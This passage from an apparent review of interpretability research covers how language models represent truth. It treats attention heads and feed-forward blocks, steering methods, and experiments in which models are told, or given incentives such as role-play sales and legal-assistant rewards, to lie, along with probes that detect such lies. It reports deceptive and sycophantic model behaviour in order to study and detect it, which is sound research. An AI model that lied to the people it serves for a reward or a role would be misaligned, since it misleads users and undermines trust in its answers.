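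Several comparisons suggest that the choice of direction and heads matters. The unaltered LLaMA had a combined score of 30.5 per cent. When Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the shift separately for each direction, the score rose to 42.3 per cent with the difference between averages, 34.8 per cent with the probe's weights and 31.2 per cent with random directions. Because of this tuning, the advantage of the difference between averages can't come from a longer shift alone, though it might in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. Shifting all 1,024 heads gave only 35.4 per cent.

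The directions learned from TruthfulQA also helped a little on other tests, without further tuning. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 per cent on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. But the intervention made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Their cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.16 to 2.48 for LLaMA and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna.

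### How special the chosen heads are

Li and colleagues selected heads by how well a probe could read truthfulness from them, which doesn't establish that the model relies on those heads. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for finding the heads behind correct reasoning, is based on the observation that truthfulness is readable from several heads, but only a small subset of them change the model's answer when altered. The method shifts only that subset.

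The selected heads may also be specific to TruthfulQA. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on selected heads of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA reached 82 per cent accuracy on unseen TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54 per cent on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether an answer was right gave 63 per cent accuracy, both on TruthfulQA and on average across the other eight.

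This weakness seems to come largely from the data. When Liu and colleagues retrained the entire model on TruthfulQA, it also reached only 57 per cent on the other datasets. Training a probe on more than 40 datasets raised its accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70 per cent, and ten examples from each dataset were enough. In these experiments, probes worked better on the outputs of attention heads than on the residual stream. The heads hold a more general signal than a probe can learn from TruthfulQA alone.

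Later steering methods have confirmed parts of Li and colleagues' result, but they also show that shifting particular heads is not the only way to make a model more truthful. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) found the same trade-off in the LLaMA-2 chat model, where shifting more heads more strongly made answers truer but less informative. *REAL* (2025) ranks the heads differently, and shifting its top 48 along the difference between averages also improved the multiple-choice scores. *LinEAS* (2025) selected no heads and instead changed the vectors after each layer's normalisation steps, gaining up to about 5 percentage points on one TruthfulQA multiple-choice measure and 7 on another.

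The size of the gains is hard to compare across years. The judge models that Li and colleagues used to score written answers are now deprecated, so *REAL* used GPT-5 mini instead. *DISCO* (2025) reports that TruthfulQA's creators have also removed outdated questions, leaving 791, and now recommend a multiple-choice test that gives one correct and one incorrect option per question.

Disabling a head can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to truth. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examined this problem on a copying task, in a model with 144 heads. Disabling the five most important heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random sets of heads. None of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect. But disabling the same five heads also affected arithmetic, and the effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger, a difference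 well within the range for random sets. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where disabling a head can disrupt almost any task.

The rise in LLaMA's error on web text shows that the 48 heads affect more than its answers to trick questions. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that heads linked to hallucination overlap with heads that make a model refuse harmful requests, and that training a model to be more truthful also made it refuse less often.

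### Heads that check a claim against the prompt

Choosing heads by probe accuracy does not show what they do. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, instead worked backwards from the answer. They studied Vicuna-33B, which has 60 layers of 52 heads each, on short puzzles. In one, Sarah is slow, Donna is rational and Steven is selfless, and the question is whether Steven is altruistic. The correct answer is "Yes".

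Swapping every component of such a large model in turn would take too long, so Ni and colleagues used attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of each swap from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small changes in each component. They began with the components that directly favour "Yes" or "No", then looked for the components that feed into those, and continued back towards the input.

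The search identified four heads in layers 14 and 15, about a quarter of the way up the model. All four act at the word the question asks about, here "altruistic". Two of them, which Ni and colleagues call True heads, compare the claim at that word with what the prompt says about Steven, and write a signal when the two match. The two False heads write a different signal when they don't match, for example when the question attributes one of Sarah's properties to Steven. They are called False heads because they signal that a claim is false, not because they make the model answer incorrectly.

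Another head later copies this signal to the last token of the prompt, where a feed-forward block at layer 36 turns it into a preference for "Yes" or "No". Interfering with the key heads substantially affected the model's performance. Patching suggests a similar route for the Chicago prompt, where a signal forms near the end of the statement and then moves to the place where the model answers.

Ni and colleagues' study uses a different standard of truth. The heads check a claim, such as whether Steven is selfless, against the prompt, and use the model's stored knowledge only to connect "selfless" with "altruistic". The study also traced the route on just eight tasks, chosen because the model could solve them reliably, so it remains unclear whether the same heads judge statements about cities.

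### What attention and feed-forward blocks add

At the full stop, each layer adds one vector from attention and one from the feed-forward block to the hidden state. Vicidomini recorded these vectors separately in his fourteen small models and fitted a truth axis to each. At the layer where truth was most readable, attention had the higher AUROC in all fourteen models. In Llama-3.2-3B, attention reached 0.887 and the feed-forward block 0.814.

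Four of the fourteen differences were smaller than 0.03, the threshold below which Vicidomini had decided to disregard them. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the two values were 0.865 and 0.859. Attention also has an advantage by design, because only attention heads can bring information about the city and the country to the full stop. Feed-forward blocks at earlier tokens may have recalled where the city is or compared it with the country, in which case attention only moved the result to the full stop.

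In every model, truth was easier to read from attention's contribution at the peak than from the full hidden state to which the layer adds it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC was 0.821 for attention and 0.690 for the full state. The full state also includes everything the previous layers added about topic, grammar and wording, which makes truth harder to find along a single axis, although this extra content doesn't by itself reduce the information about earlier tokens.

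Vicidomini next projected each part's contribution onto the truth axis and compared the averages for true and false statements. A positive gap means the contribution pushes true statements towards the true side. In thirteen models, the feed-forward block's gap was positive at the peak layer and negative at the next one. Phi-2 was the exception, as its gap was negative at both layers.

Vicidomini fitted the axis at other layers to test whether the feed-forward block pushes toward truth up to the peak and away from it afterwards, as this result suggested. The change of sign moved with the axis. In the standard models, the block's output appeared to point along the axis at whichever layer he had chosen and against it one layer later.

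The first half of this pattern is largely an artefact. A layer's final hidden state includes the feed-forward block's contribution, so an axis fitted there will tend to agree with that contribution. When Vicidomini fitted the axis just before the feed-forward block added its output, the agreement disappeared. In Llama-3.2-3B at layer 9, attention separated true from false statements by 1.63 standard deviations in the direction of the axis, while the feed-forward block separated them by 1.43 in the opposite direction. Phi-2 showed the same opposition under this test. In the larger Granite model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, the feed-forward block still agreed with the axis.

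To test whether this opposition makes truth harder to read later on, Vicidomini split the feed-forward contribution f into two parts. With v as the truth axis, scaled to length 1, the part along the axis is

f_along = (f · v) v

and the rest, f − f_along, is at right angles to it. He removed f_along in layers after the peak and measured the AUROC further up along an axis he had fitted beforehand. This was done 18 times across six models, and readability improved in 17 cases. Removing a random direction instead changed the AUROC by no more than 0.001.

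However, the average improvement was only 0.014, much less than most of the decline after the peak. Vicidomini reports a probability of 0.00007 of getting 17 improvements in 18 tests by chance, but this treats the tests as independent when several come from the same model. Unlike the tests on the Chicago prompt, these tests measured whether truth became easier to read in later layers, not whether the model's answers became more accurate.

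Switching off entire components over three layers had larger effects. The next table gives the AUROC before and after these layers, with a new axis fitted in each condition.

| Model | Before the three layers | After, without feed-forward | After, unaltered | After, without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.847 | 0.740 | 0.593 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.793 | 0.738 |
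| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.815 | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.551 | 0.531 |
| Phi-2 | 0.694 | 0.711 | 0.655 | 0.630 |
| Granite-3B-A800M | 0.682 | 0.701 | 0.570 | 0.581 |
| Granite-1B-A400M | 0.662 | 0.682 | 0.607 | 0.562 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.616 | 0.664 | 0.555 | 0.527 |

Without the feed-forward blocks, truth was more readable after the three layers than before them in all nine models. Attention therefore continues to add to the signal after the peak, but the feed-forward blocks remove more than it adds. Without attention, truth was less readable than in the unaltered model in eight of the nine cases. In the larger Granite model it was slightly more readable, but the difference is within the sampling error.

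These gains are much larger than 0.014, partly because switching off a feed-forward block removes its entire output, including information unrelated to truth that can obscure the signal. The direction of the signal also changes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B without feed-forward blocks, the AUROC was 0.815 along a new axis but 0.757 along the axis from the unaltered model.

Vicidomini also looked inside the feed-forward block, which in most of these models multiplies a list of numbers that determines what to write (the value) by another that determines how much of it to let through (the gate). He replaced each list in turn with its average over the true and false sentences of a pair, so that it no longer differed between them. Doing this to the value improved readability in all seven models he tested, by 0.064 to 0.123, and helped more than doing it to the gate in every model except TinyLlama. Most of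 the interference therefore seems to come from what the block writes.

The feed-forward blocks do more than erase a verdict, though. When Vicidomini kept only the part of their output along the truth axis, truth became less readable in later layers in three models, by 0.021 to 0.033. The removed part could not affect the reading along the axis in its own layer, so later layers must have used it to rebuild some of the truth signal. Vicidomini suggests that the model has by then shifted from representing the fact to predicting the next word.

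## Experiments with instructed lying: where the truth and the answer part

Vicidomini suggests that later layers shift from representing whether a statement is true to predicting the next word. This is hard to test when a model answers honestly, because its answer matches the truth. Researchers therefore show a model the same statements twice, telling it to answer honestly the first time and falsely the second.

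| Statement | Instruction | Statement is true | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Answer honestly | yes | "True" |
| The city of Paris is in Peru. | Answer honestly | no | "False" |
| The city of Paris is in France. | Lie | yes | "False" |
| The city of Paris is in Peru. | Lie | no | "True" |

A probe trained under the honest instruction may have learned to detect either the fact or the answer (the last two columns). Under the lying instruction, its AUROC will be near 1 if it detects the fact and near 0 if it detects the answer. Repeating the test at every layer shows the depth at which the model's representations of the two diverge. Training a probe only under the lying instruction would not distinguish them, because the answer is then always the opposite of the fact, and a probe for one is also a probe for the other with its sign reversed.

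### Getting a model to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used this design on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. Their statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. To rule out ignorance as the cause of wrong answers, they kept only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version labelled correctly with a probability above 0.85. They counted the model as lying only if its accuracy fell far below one half. Guessing would give an accuracy of about one half, and a model can't be wrong almost every time without information about the right answers.

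With Campbell and colleagues' first lying prompts, the model lied about true statements by starting its reply with "False", but when it lied about false ones it often began with filler such as "That's simple!" and produced the word "true" only later. They solved this by writing the start of the reply themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". Fewer than 5 per cent of the model's answers were then correct under the best lying prompts, compared with more than 95 per cent under the best honest prompts.

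Other models follow such orders less reliably. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told seven models to be deceptive. On plain affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97 to 10 per cent. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter version fell only from 99 to 60 per cent, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 96 to 92. Accuracy near 50 per cent is the least useful outcome, because the model may be giving the same word every time. Some studies therefore analyse only cases where the model lied.

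### Truth directions that turn around

Campbell and colleagues trained a probe on the output of every attention head at the last token before the answer. They trained each probe with the model instructed either to answer honestly or to lie, then tested it under the other instruction. In the early to middle layers, a fair number of probes transferred well, some with about 90 per cent accuracy. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many fell as low as 10 per cent, meaning they misclassified nearly every statement. The weights of the honest and lying probes were similar before this point and opposite after it.

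Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, computed two difference-in-means truth directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one under an honest prompt and one under a lying prompt. In the first layers, the hidden states from the two conditions largely overlap. True and false statements then separate, and the two truth directions are almost parallel. The directions begin to diverge at about layer 9, become perpendicular in the middle layers and are nearly opposite in the late ones.

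Yang and colleagues call this rotation and explain it as a process with two stages. The model first retrieves the fact, then transforms its representation of the fact to suit the instruction. To compare prompts and tasks, they reduce the whole curve to one number. If c_i is the cosine between the two truth directions at layer i, then

r = the largest value of c_i − c_j, with i in the first half of the layers and j in the second half

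A value of 0 means no rotation, and 2 means the directions went from identical to opposite. The average for lying was 1.45 across 148 differently worded prompts.

An invented example shows how such a value can arise. Suppose the fact adds an arrow t of constant length to the hidden state, and the coming answer adds an arrow a at right angles to it, which grows with depth. Under the honest instruction the two always agree, so the truth direction is t + a. Under the lying instruction they always disagree, so it is t − a. The cosine between these directions is

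(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²)

| Layer | Length of t (fact) | Length of a (answer) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 18 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 26 | 3 | 6 | −0.6 |

The largest drop is from 1 to −0.6, so r = 1.6, even though neither arrow has changed direction. The arrow for the fact also keeps its length, and the model adds a second signal, the answer, that eventually outweighs it. The arithmetic is the same as for "not", with the general and polarity-dependent directions in place of t and a. Measured cosines can therefore show roughly when the answer begins to dominate, but they can't distinguish a model that transforms the fact from one that leaves it unchanged and adds the answer.

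The late reversal is also almost inevitable at tokens near the answer, because a hidden state about to produce "False" must differ from one about to produce "True", and the lying instruction swaps the two words. It is more informative that the directions start out parallel and begin to diverge at about layer 9. A model told at the outset to lie could in principle have computed a reversed verdict from the start, but these results suggest that it doesn't.

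The model may still first retrieve something other than the statement's truth. In the same Llama model, Poulis and colleagues found that probes in layers 4 to 10 detect whether the city and country match and classify negated statements backwards. If that also holds at the tokens Yang and colleagues used, the parallel directions before layer 9 could represent this match. Testing negated statements under both instructions would help settle this, because a model told to lie would have to apply both the "not" and the instruction.

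### The same turn without a lie

Yang and colleagues applied the measure to three more tasks. In the sycophancy task, the model receives a system prompt with an instruction to agree with the user, who then states a wrong opinion about the statement. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on from Bob's point of view. In the comparison prompt, it has to give Alice's view, which is stated in the text. The hallucination task compares statements that the model labels correctly in at least eight of ten attempts with statements that it labels incorrectly in at least eight of ten. Yang and colleagues expected no rotation in this task because the prompt contains no instruction to change the answer.

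| Task | Prompts | Average rotation r | Estimated probability of such a value with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The spatial result matters most for lie detection. The direction that separates left from right reverses almost as strongly as the truth direction does under an order to lie, even though the spatial task involves no deception. Rotation therefore appears when a model has to turn one answer into its opposite, and is not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

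Yang and colleagues present sycophancy as another clear case, since the directions are again nearly opposite. But shuffled labels gave a value at least as high 63 per cent of the time. Shuffling may be too strict a baseline, because a random split rarely puts equal numbers of true statements in both groups. The shuffled directions then contain some of the real difference between true and false, which reverses in the same way. Another weakness of the task is that the user's opinion is always wrong, so the model can give the expected answer by copying it, without retrieving the fact.

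Hallucination was meant as the control, but it passed the significance test that sycophancy failed. Its value of 0.88 is smaller, and a drop of that size would only turn parallel directions to about right angles. The two directions also come from different statements here, whereas the lying experiment uses the same statements twice. Yang and colleagues point out that the cosine means less in this task because the hidden states form curves instead of two clusters. True and false were harder to separate for the statements the model got wrong, which fits the idea that the model has no stable fact to start from.

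### The heads that pass on the order to lie

Campbell and colleagues used activation patching to find what makes the model lie. They ran the same question under both instructions and copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2 to 63 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the patch mostly stopped the lying but only partly restored correct answers.

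They then searched the 320 heads in these layers. Using 50 statements about scientific facts, they patched all the heads but one, leaving out each head in turn. Omitting a head lowered accuracy in only 46 cases, and these 46 heads make up 0.9 per cent of the model's heads. Patching just these 46 gave 83 per cent correct answers on the full set of scientific facts, more than patching all 320. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads counteract the change. Copying the 46 heads' outputs in the opposite direction, from a lying run into an honest one, lowered accuracy from 96 to 20 per cent.

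Patching the same heads also worked on other topics, though unevenly. With the original prompt, the patched model answered 72 per cent of questions about companies correctly but only 40 per cent of those about inventions. With a different lying prompt and a different start to the reply, it answered 89 to 99 per cent correctly on all six topics.

The effect depends heavily on how many tokens the patch covers.

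| Final tokens patched | Correct, scientific facts | Correct, cities |
|---|---|---|
| None (lying prompt) | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 49.1% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 49.1% |
| 15 | 70.4% | 65.2% |
| 20 | 81.1% | 67.9% |
| 25 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
| Honest prompt, no patch | 96.2% | 83.9% |

Changing the heads at the last token alone has almost no effect, even though the answer comes directly after it. For scientific facts, the largest gain comes from adding the eleventh to fifteenth tokens from the end. For cities, adding these tokens gives 16 percentage points, less than half the gain from the second to fifth tokens. By a rough count, the prepared start of the reply takes up a dozen tokens, so the eleventh to fifteenth lie near the border between the user's question and the reply.

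Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied the border between the user's turn and the model's in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is marked by a few fixed tokens. They told the model to lie about the capital of Australia and converted its hidden states at each layer into next-word probabilities. At the question mark, the late layers favoured "Canberra", the correct answer. At one of the markers, the leading prediction shifted between "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". At the last token, the final prediction was "Melbourne". In this example, the correct answer and the lie appeared at different tokens as well as at different stages of processing.

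Next, Huan and colleagues set the output of chosen parts to zero. Doing this to the feed-forward blocks at the markers, in layers 1 to 15, often made the model tell the truth despite its instructions. They also cut attention links and pieced together a route:

1. Around layer 10, the markers take in the subject of the question, such as "Australia".
2. Around layers 11 and 12, they take in the instruction to lie.
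3. Around layer 13, the last token takes in what the markers have gathered.

When the prompt asked for the truth, switching off the same parts had little effect. Huan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the markers as a scratchpad specifically for lying. But inventing a false capital takes an extra step that recalling the true one doesn't, so the model might use the markers for any task with such a step. Testing this would require an equally demanding instruction that doesn't involve lying.

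Only a few heads in layers 13 and 15 had a large effect on lying when switched off, most clearly head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15. Huan and colleagues then added heads to the set one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced lying most. With 12 of its 1,024 heads switched off, the model gave wrong answers under instructions to lie no more often than when it hadn't been told to lie. When told to lie about Jeff Bezos, it called him a line cook from New Orleans with no heads switched off, but named him as the founder of Amazon with 20 switched off.

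Yang and colleagues found the heads with the largest effects in layers 13 to 15. They used the same model as Huan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two studies amount to a replication within one model and provide no evidence about others. The replication is still useful because the methods differ. Huan and colleagues asked open questions and switched heads off, while Yang and colleagues asked for "True" or "False" and copied head outputs from lying runs into honest ones.

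The copied outputs were averages over the lying runs. An average over many statements can hardly encode whether any particular one is true, so these heads probably transmit the instruction to lie, and later parts of the model probably compute the false answer. Campbell and colleagues instead copied outputs from an honest run on the same statement. Those outputs could contain the correct answer as well as the instruction, so their patches don't show whether the heads transmit only the instruction. They note that the signal they found could represent truth, intent or the answer word.

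As Yang and colleagues patched more of the top heads at once, up to 30, the answers and the rotation shifted together towards those of a lying run. Patching random heads had almost no effect on either. Yang and colleagues conclude only that the rotation and the lie seem to have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. If the late truth directions partly represent the coming answer, any patch that changes the answer will also change the cosine.

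Long and colleagues also measured the effect of the instruction in this Llama model using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a long list of features of which only a few are active. The average features under honest and deceptive instructions became much less alike between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral instructions stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. These averages mix true and false statements, so they show at which layers the instruction changes the hidden states but not what happens to the truth signal.

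| Study | Model | Layers | Relative depth | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | LLaMA-2 70B chat | 19 to 23 of 80 | 0.24 to 0.29 | Patching heads restores correct answers |
| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 to 15 of 32 | 0.31 to 0.47 | Switching off attention reduces lying |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 to 15 of 32 | 0.41 to 0.47 | Patching heads changes answers and rotation |
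| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10 to 16 of 32 | 0.31 to 0.50 | Honest and deceptive features diverge |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 to 23 of 28 | 0.46 to 0.82 | Switching off parts reduces lying |

The range for the Qwen model is the least certain, because Huan and colleagues also give it as layers 10 to 20. Even so, the order to lie takes effect at clearly different relative depths in different models. In the largest model, it takes effect well before the layers that write the answer. Campbell and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention directly favours the correct or the incorrect word. They found almost no direct contribution before layer 40, and most of it came from layers 45 to 75.

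### Mistakes that are not the opposite of the truth

These results don't settle whether a lying model still represents the fact in its late layers. Long and colleagues argue that it does, and that the model only changes which word it selects at a late stage. Their evidence is that they could predict the model's answer from its hidden states under every instruction, most accurately at about layer 14 in the Llama model and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, with the instructed answer as the label. Because a lie is the exact opposite of the truth here, a probe could predict it from either a preserved fact or a prepared answer, and the results don't show which one the probes detected.

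Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had avoided the problem before these studies of the Llama model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it mentions Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

| Sum | Correct | Answer for Alice | Answer for Bob |
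|---|---|---|---|
| 37 + 15 = 52 | yes | "True" | "False" |
| 37 + 15 = 62 | no | "False" | "True" |
| 37 + 15 = 48 | no | "False" | "False" |

Because of cases like the last row, Bob's answer is not always the opposite of the truth, so a probe can learn one without learning the other. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 models. They trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. On questions where Bob's answer differs from the facts, probes in the middle layers usually matched the facts, while probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer.

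This gives a reason to prefer an earlier layer even when a later one scores slightly better on honest answers. Mallen and colleagues propose taking the first layer ℓ that satisfies

AUROC(ℓ) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

where both values come from unseen questions of the same kind as the training data. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule selects the first layer with at least 0.88. It needs no examples of false answers, which is useful when nobody knows which of a model's answers are false.

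The best probe compared the hidden states produced by adding each possible answer to the prompt. It recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. In a harder test, the probe was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe that had learned Bob's labels and 0.87 for one trained and tested with correct labels on Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about 75 per cent of the gap between those two scores.

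Mallen and colleagues also trained a probe on the last layer, using Bob's prompts with correct labels. Its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's prompts. The fact can therefore still be read from the last layer when the model is about to give a wrong answer, although a probe trained on honest answers may use the wrong direction to read it. This is evidence that the model adds an answer beside the fact, as in the invented example, rather than overwriting the fact.

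Mallen and colleagues mostly fine-tuned with a method that changes the model very little, which may have made this outcome more likely. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69 per cent of the gap in the harder test, compared with 76 per cent for the same models under the lighter method. The models also learned Bob's mistakes in training, so they may reach a false answer differently from a model instructed to lie.

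### Orders and incentives

A model may treat an instruction to lie much like an instruction to give the opposite answer. Campbell and colleagues tried a prompt that told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies. This would have been a good control, but the model mostly didn't follow it and still answered 81 per cent of the questions about scientific facts correctly. Under the main lying prompt, with the same start to the reply, it answered 4 per cent correctly.

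To study something closer to purposeful deception, Yang and colleagues gave the model roles with an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so. In one, it plays a Volkswagen salesperson, and a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident. In another, it plays a legal assistant that earns a high reward if the client picks the more expensive service, although the cheaper one fits better. The model sometimes lied, and when it did, its truth direction again turned away from the honest one across the layers.

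Yang and colleagues then tested whether a classifier for instructed lying would also work when the model had an incentive to lie instead. For each prompt, they measured the hidden state at every layer along three directions, which separate true from false statements, honest from lying instructions, and successful from failed lies. A simple classifier used these measurements to sort prompts by whether the model answered honestly under an honest instruction, lied, or answered truthfully despite an instruction or incentive to lie.

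| Training prompts | Accuracy on orders to lie | Accuracy on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Orders to lie | 90% | 68% |
| Role-play | 76% | 82% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent, so some of what the classifier learns transfers in both directions. What transfers may be only whether the answer will be false. With three equally common classes, a classifier that recognised every lie and guessed between the other two classes would reach 67 per cent, almost exactly the result for training on orders and testing on role-play. Accuracy also fell from 90 to 77 per cent on lying prompts absent from the training data, so the classifier depends partly on the wording of the orders.

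To test the link, Huan and colleagues computed a direction from 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth, and shifted the model's hidden states along it in layers 10 to 15. When the model was told to lie, the shift raised the share of honest answers from 20 to 60 per cent. They also applied this kind of shift to a sales agent that talked to a simulated buyer for three rounds, and scored the agent for honesty and sales. The shift made the agent more honest but less successful at selling. At a given level of honesty, though, it sold more than agents made honest through prompts alone.

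This is better evidence of a connection than the classifier's results, because a direction learned from instructed lying also changed uninstructed behaviour. The mechanism could still differ, since a shift towards plain factual answers would make a model playing a salesperson more honest whatever caused its false claims, just as a constant shift made LLaMA more cautious on TruthfulQA.

The role-play prompts also give the model much of what a deceiver would have to work out alone. They set the goal, and the legal example also states the fact to conceal, so the model doesn't need to retrieve it from memory. In the emissions example, the model has to supply the fact itself, so that example matches the two-stage account more closely.

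## A one-layer model that learns a truth direction

Probes and interventions locate a truth signal in trained models, but they don't explain why a network trained only to predict the next token would develop one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation and work it out in a one-layer model, where every number can be traced from input to output.

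### Why truth can help with prediction

The explanation assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If a writer claims that the moon landing was a hoax and continues "and that the Earth is", the next word is more likely to be "flat" than in an astronomy book. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second claim better.

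Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event was a fact. The annotators were certain about 71,274 events and marked 2.09 per cent of them as false. If the false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high.

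However, labels of this kind usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The army did not attack", the attack is labeled false, although the sentence may be true. The figures may therefore show only that some articles contain many denials, which would support the hypothesis less than a clustering of false claims would.

### Texts of four tokens

In natural text, style and topic also give clues about whether a claim is true. To remove these clues, Ravfogel and colleagues invented a language in which every text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With countries as subjects and capitals as attributes, "France Paris Peru Lima" is a true text. A fraction ρ of the texts are true. In the others, a program draws both attributes at random, as in "France Cairo Peru Oslo".

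Suppose ρ is 0.99 and there are 512 attributes. A model that has memorised every capital but ignores the first error will give "Lima" a probability of about 0.99 after "France Cairo Peru". The best prediction is 1/512, because the wrong capital shows that the text is a random one. With a very large number of attributes, the average gain from knowing whether the text is true is

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

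This is 1 bit per text when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99. The benefit of representing truth is therefore small when false texts are rare, but it is zero only when there are none.

### How a mismatch makes the vector longer

The simplest version of the model has one layer and no feed-forward block. Its attention is uniform, so each token receives the average of the contributions from all tokens so far. The vector has one entry for each word as an input, another for each word as a prediction, and one for each position in the text. After adding the attention output, the model divides the vector by its length. This is a basic form of layer normalisation, which transformers use to keep their vectors at a steady scale.

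Training adjusts only what each token contributes through attention, and it settles on this pattern:

- A subject adds a prediction of its own attribute and subtracts itself. "France" adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts the input "France".
- An attribute does the reverse. "Paris" adds the input "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris".

The contribution of "France" cancels with that of "Paris" but not with that of "Cairo". The following example uses three countries, gives every contribution a strength of 3, and leaves out the model's small adjustments for position. At the third token, "Peru", attention averages over three tokens, so each contribution arrives with a strength of 1. The table omits entries that are zero in both texts, except the one for the input "Peru", where the starting value of 1 and the contribution of −1 cancel.

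| Entry at "Peru" | After "France Paris Peru" | After "France Cairo Peru" |
|---|---|---|
| Input "France" | 0 | −1 |
| Input "Egypt" | 0 | 1 |
| Input "Peru" | 0 | 0 |
| Third position | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction "Paris" | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction "Cairo" | 0 | −1 |
| Prediction "Lima" | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the vector | √2 = 1.41 | √6 = 2.45 |
| Third position, after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Prediction "Lima", after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.41 |
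| Probability of "Lima" | 76% | 38% |

The false statement leaves four extra entries in the vector and makes it longer, so dividing by the length shrinks the prediction of "Lima" more. To get the probabilities, the model multiplies the normalised predictions by the square root of the number of entries, which is 15 here, and applies the usual exponential formula. "Paris" also gets 38 per cent in the false text, and Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the correct attributes of the two subjects always tie after a false first statement. The model rightly becomes less confident in what it has memorised, but doesn't reach the ideal of one third for each capital.

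The same division creates the truth direction. Before normalisation, the entry for the third position is 1 in both texts. Afterwards it is 0.71 in one and 0.41 in the other, so a probe can separate true from false using this entry alone, with a threshold between the two values.

Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones. Swapping the capitals in two true beginnings, "France Paris" and "Egypt Cairo", gives two false ones. The model adds each token's contribution, so the vectors of the true pair have the same sum as those of the false pair. Any weighted sum of the entries therefore gives both pairs the same total score, and can't place both true statements above a threshold and both false ones below it. Separating them requires a step other than addition, and the only such step in this model before the final probabilities is normalisation,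 which divides the vector by its length.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained one-layer models in which the starting vectors and the attention weights could change. These models had 512 subjects, 512 attributes and vectors of 256 numbers, and 99 per cent of the texts were true. Learning took place in two phases:

1. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the models memorised the facts. They predicted over 99 per cent of the attributes in true texts correctly, but gave the memorised attribute a probability near 1 in false texts too.
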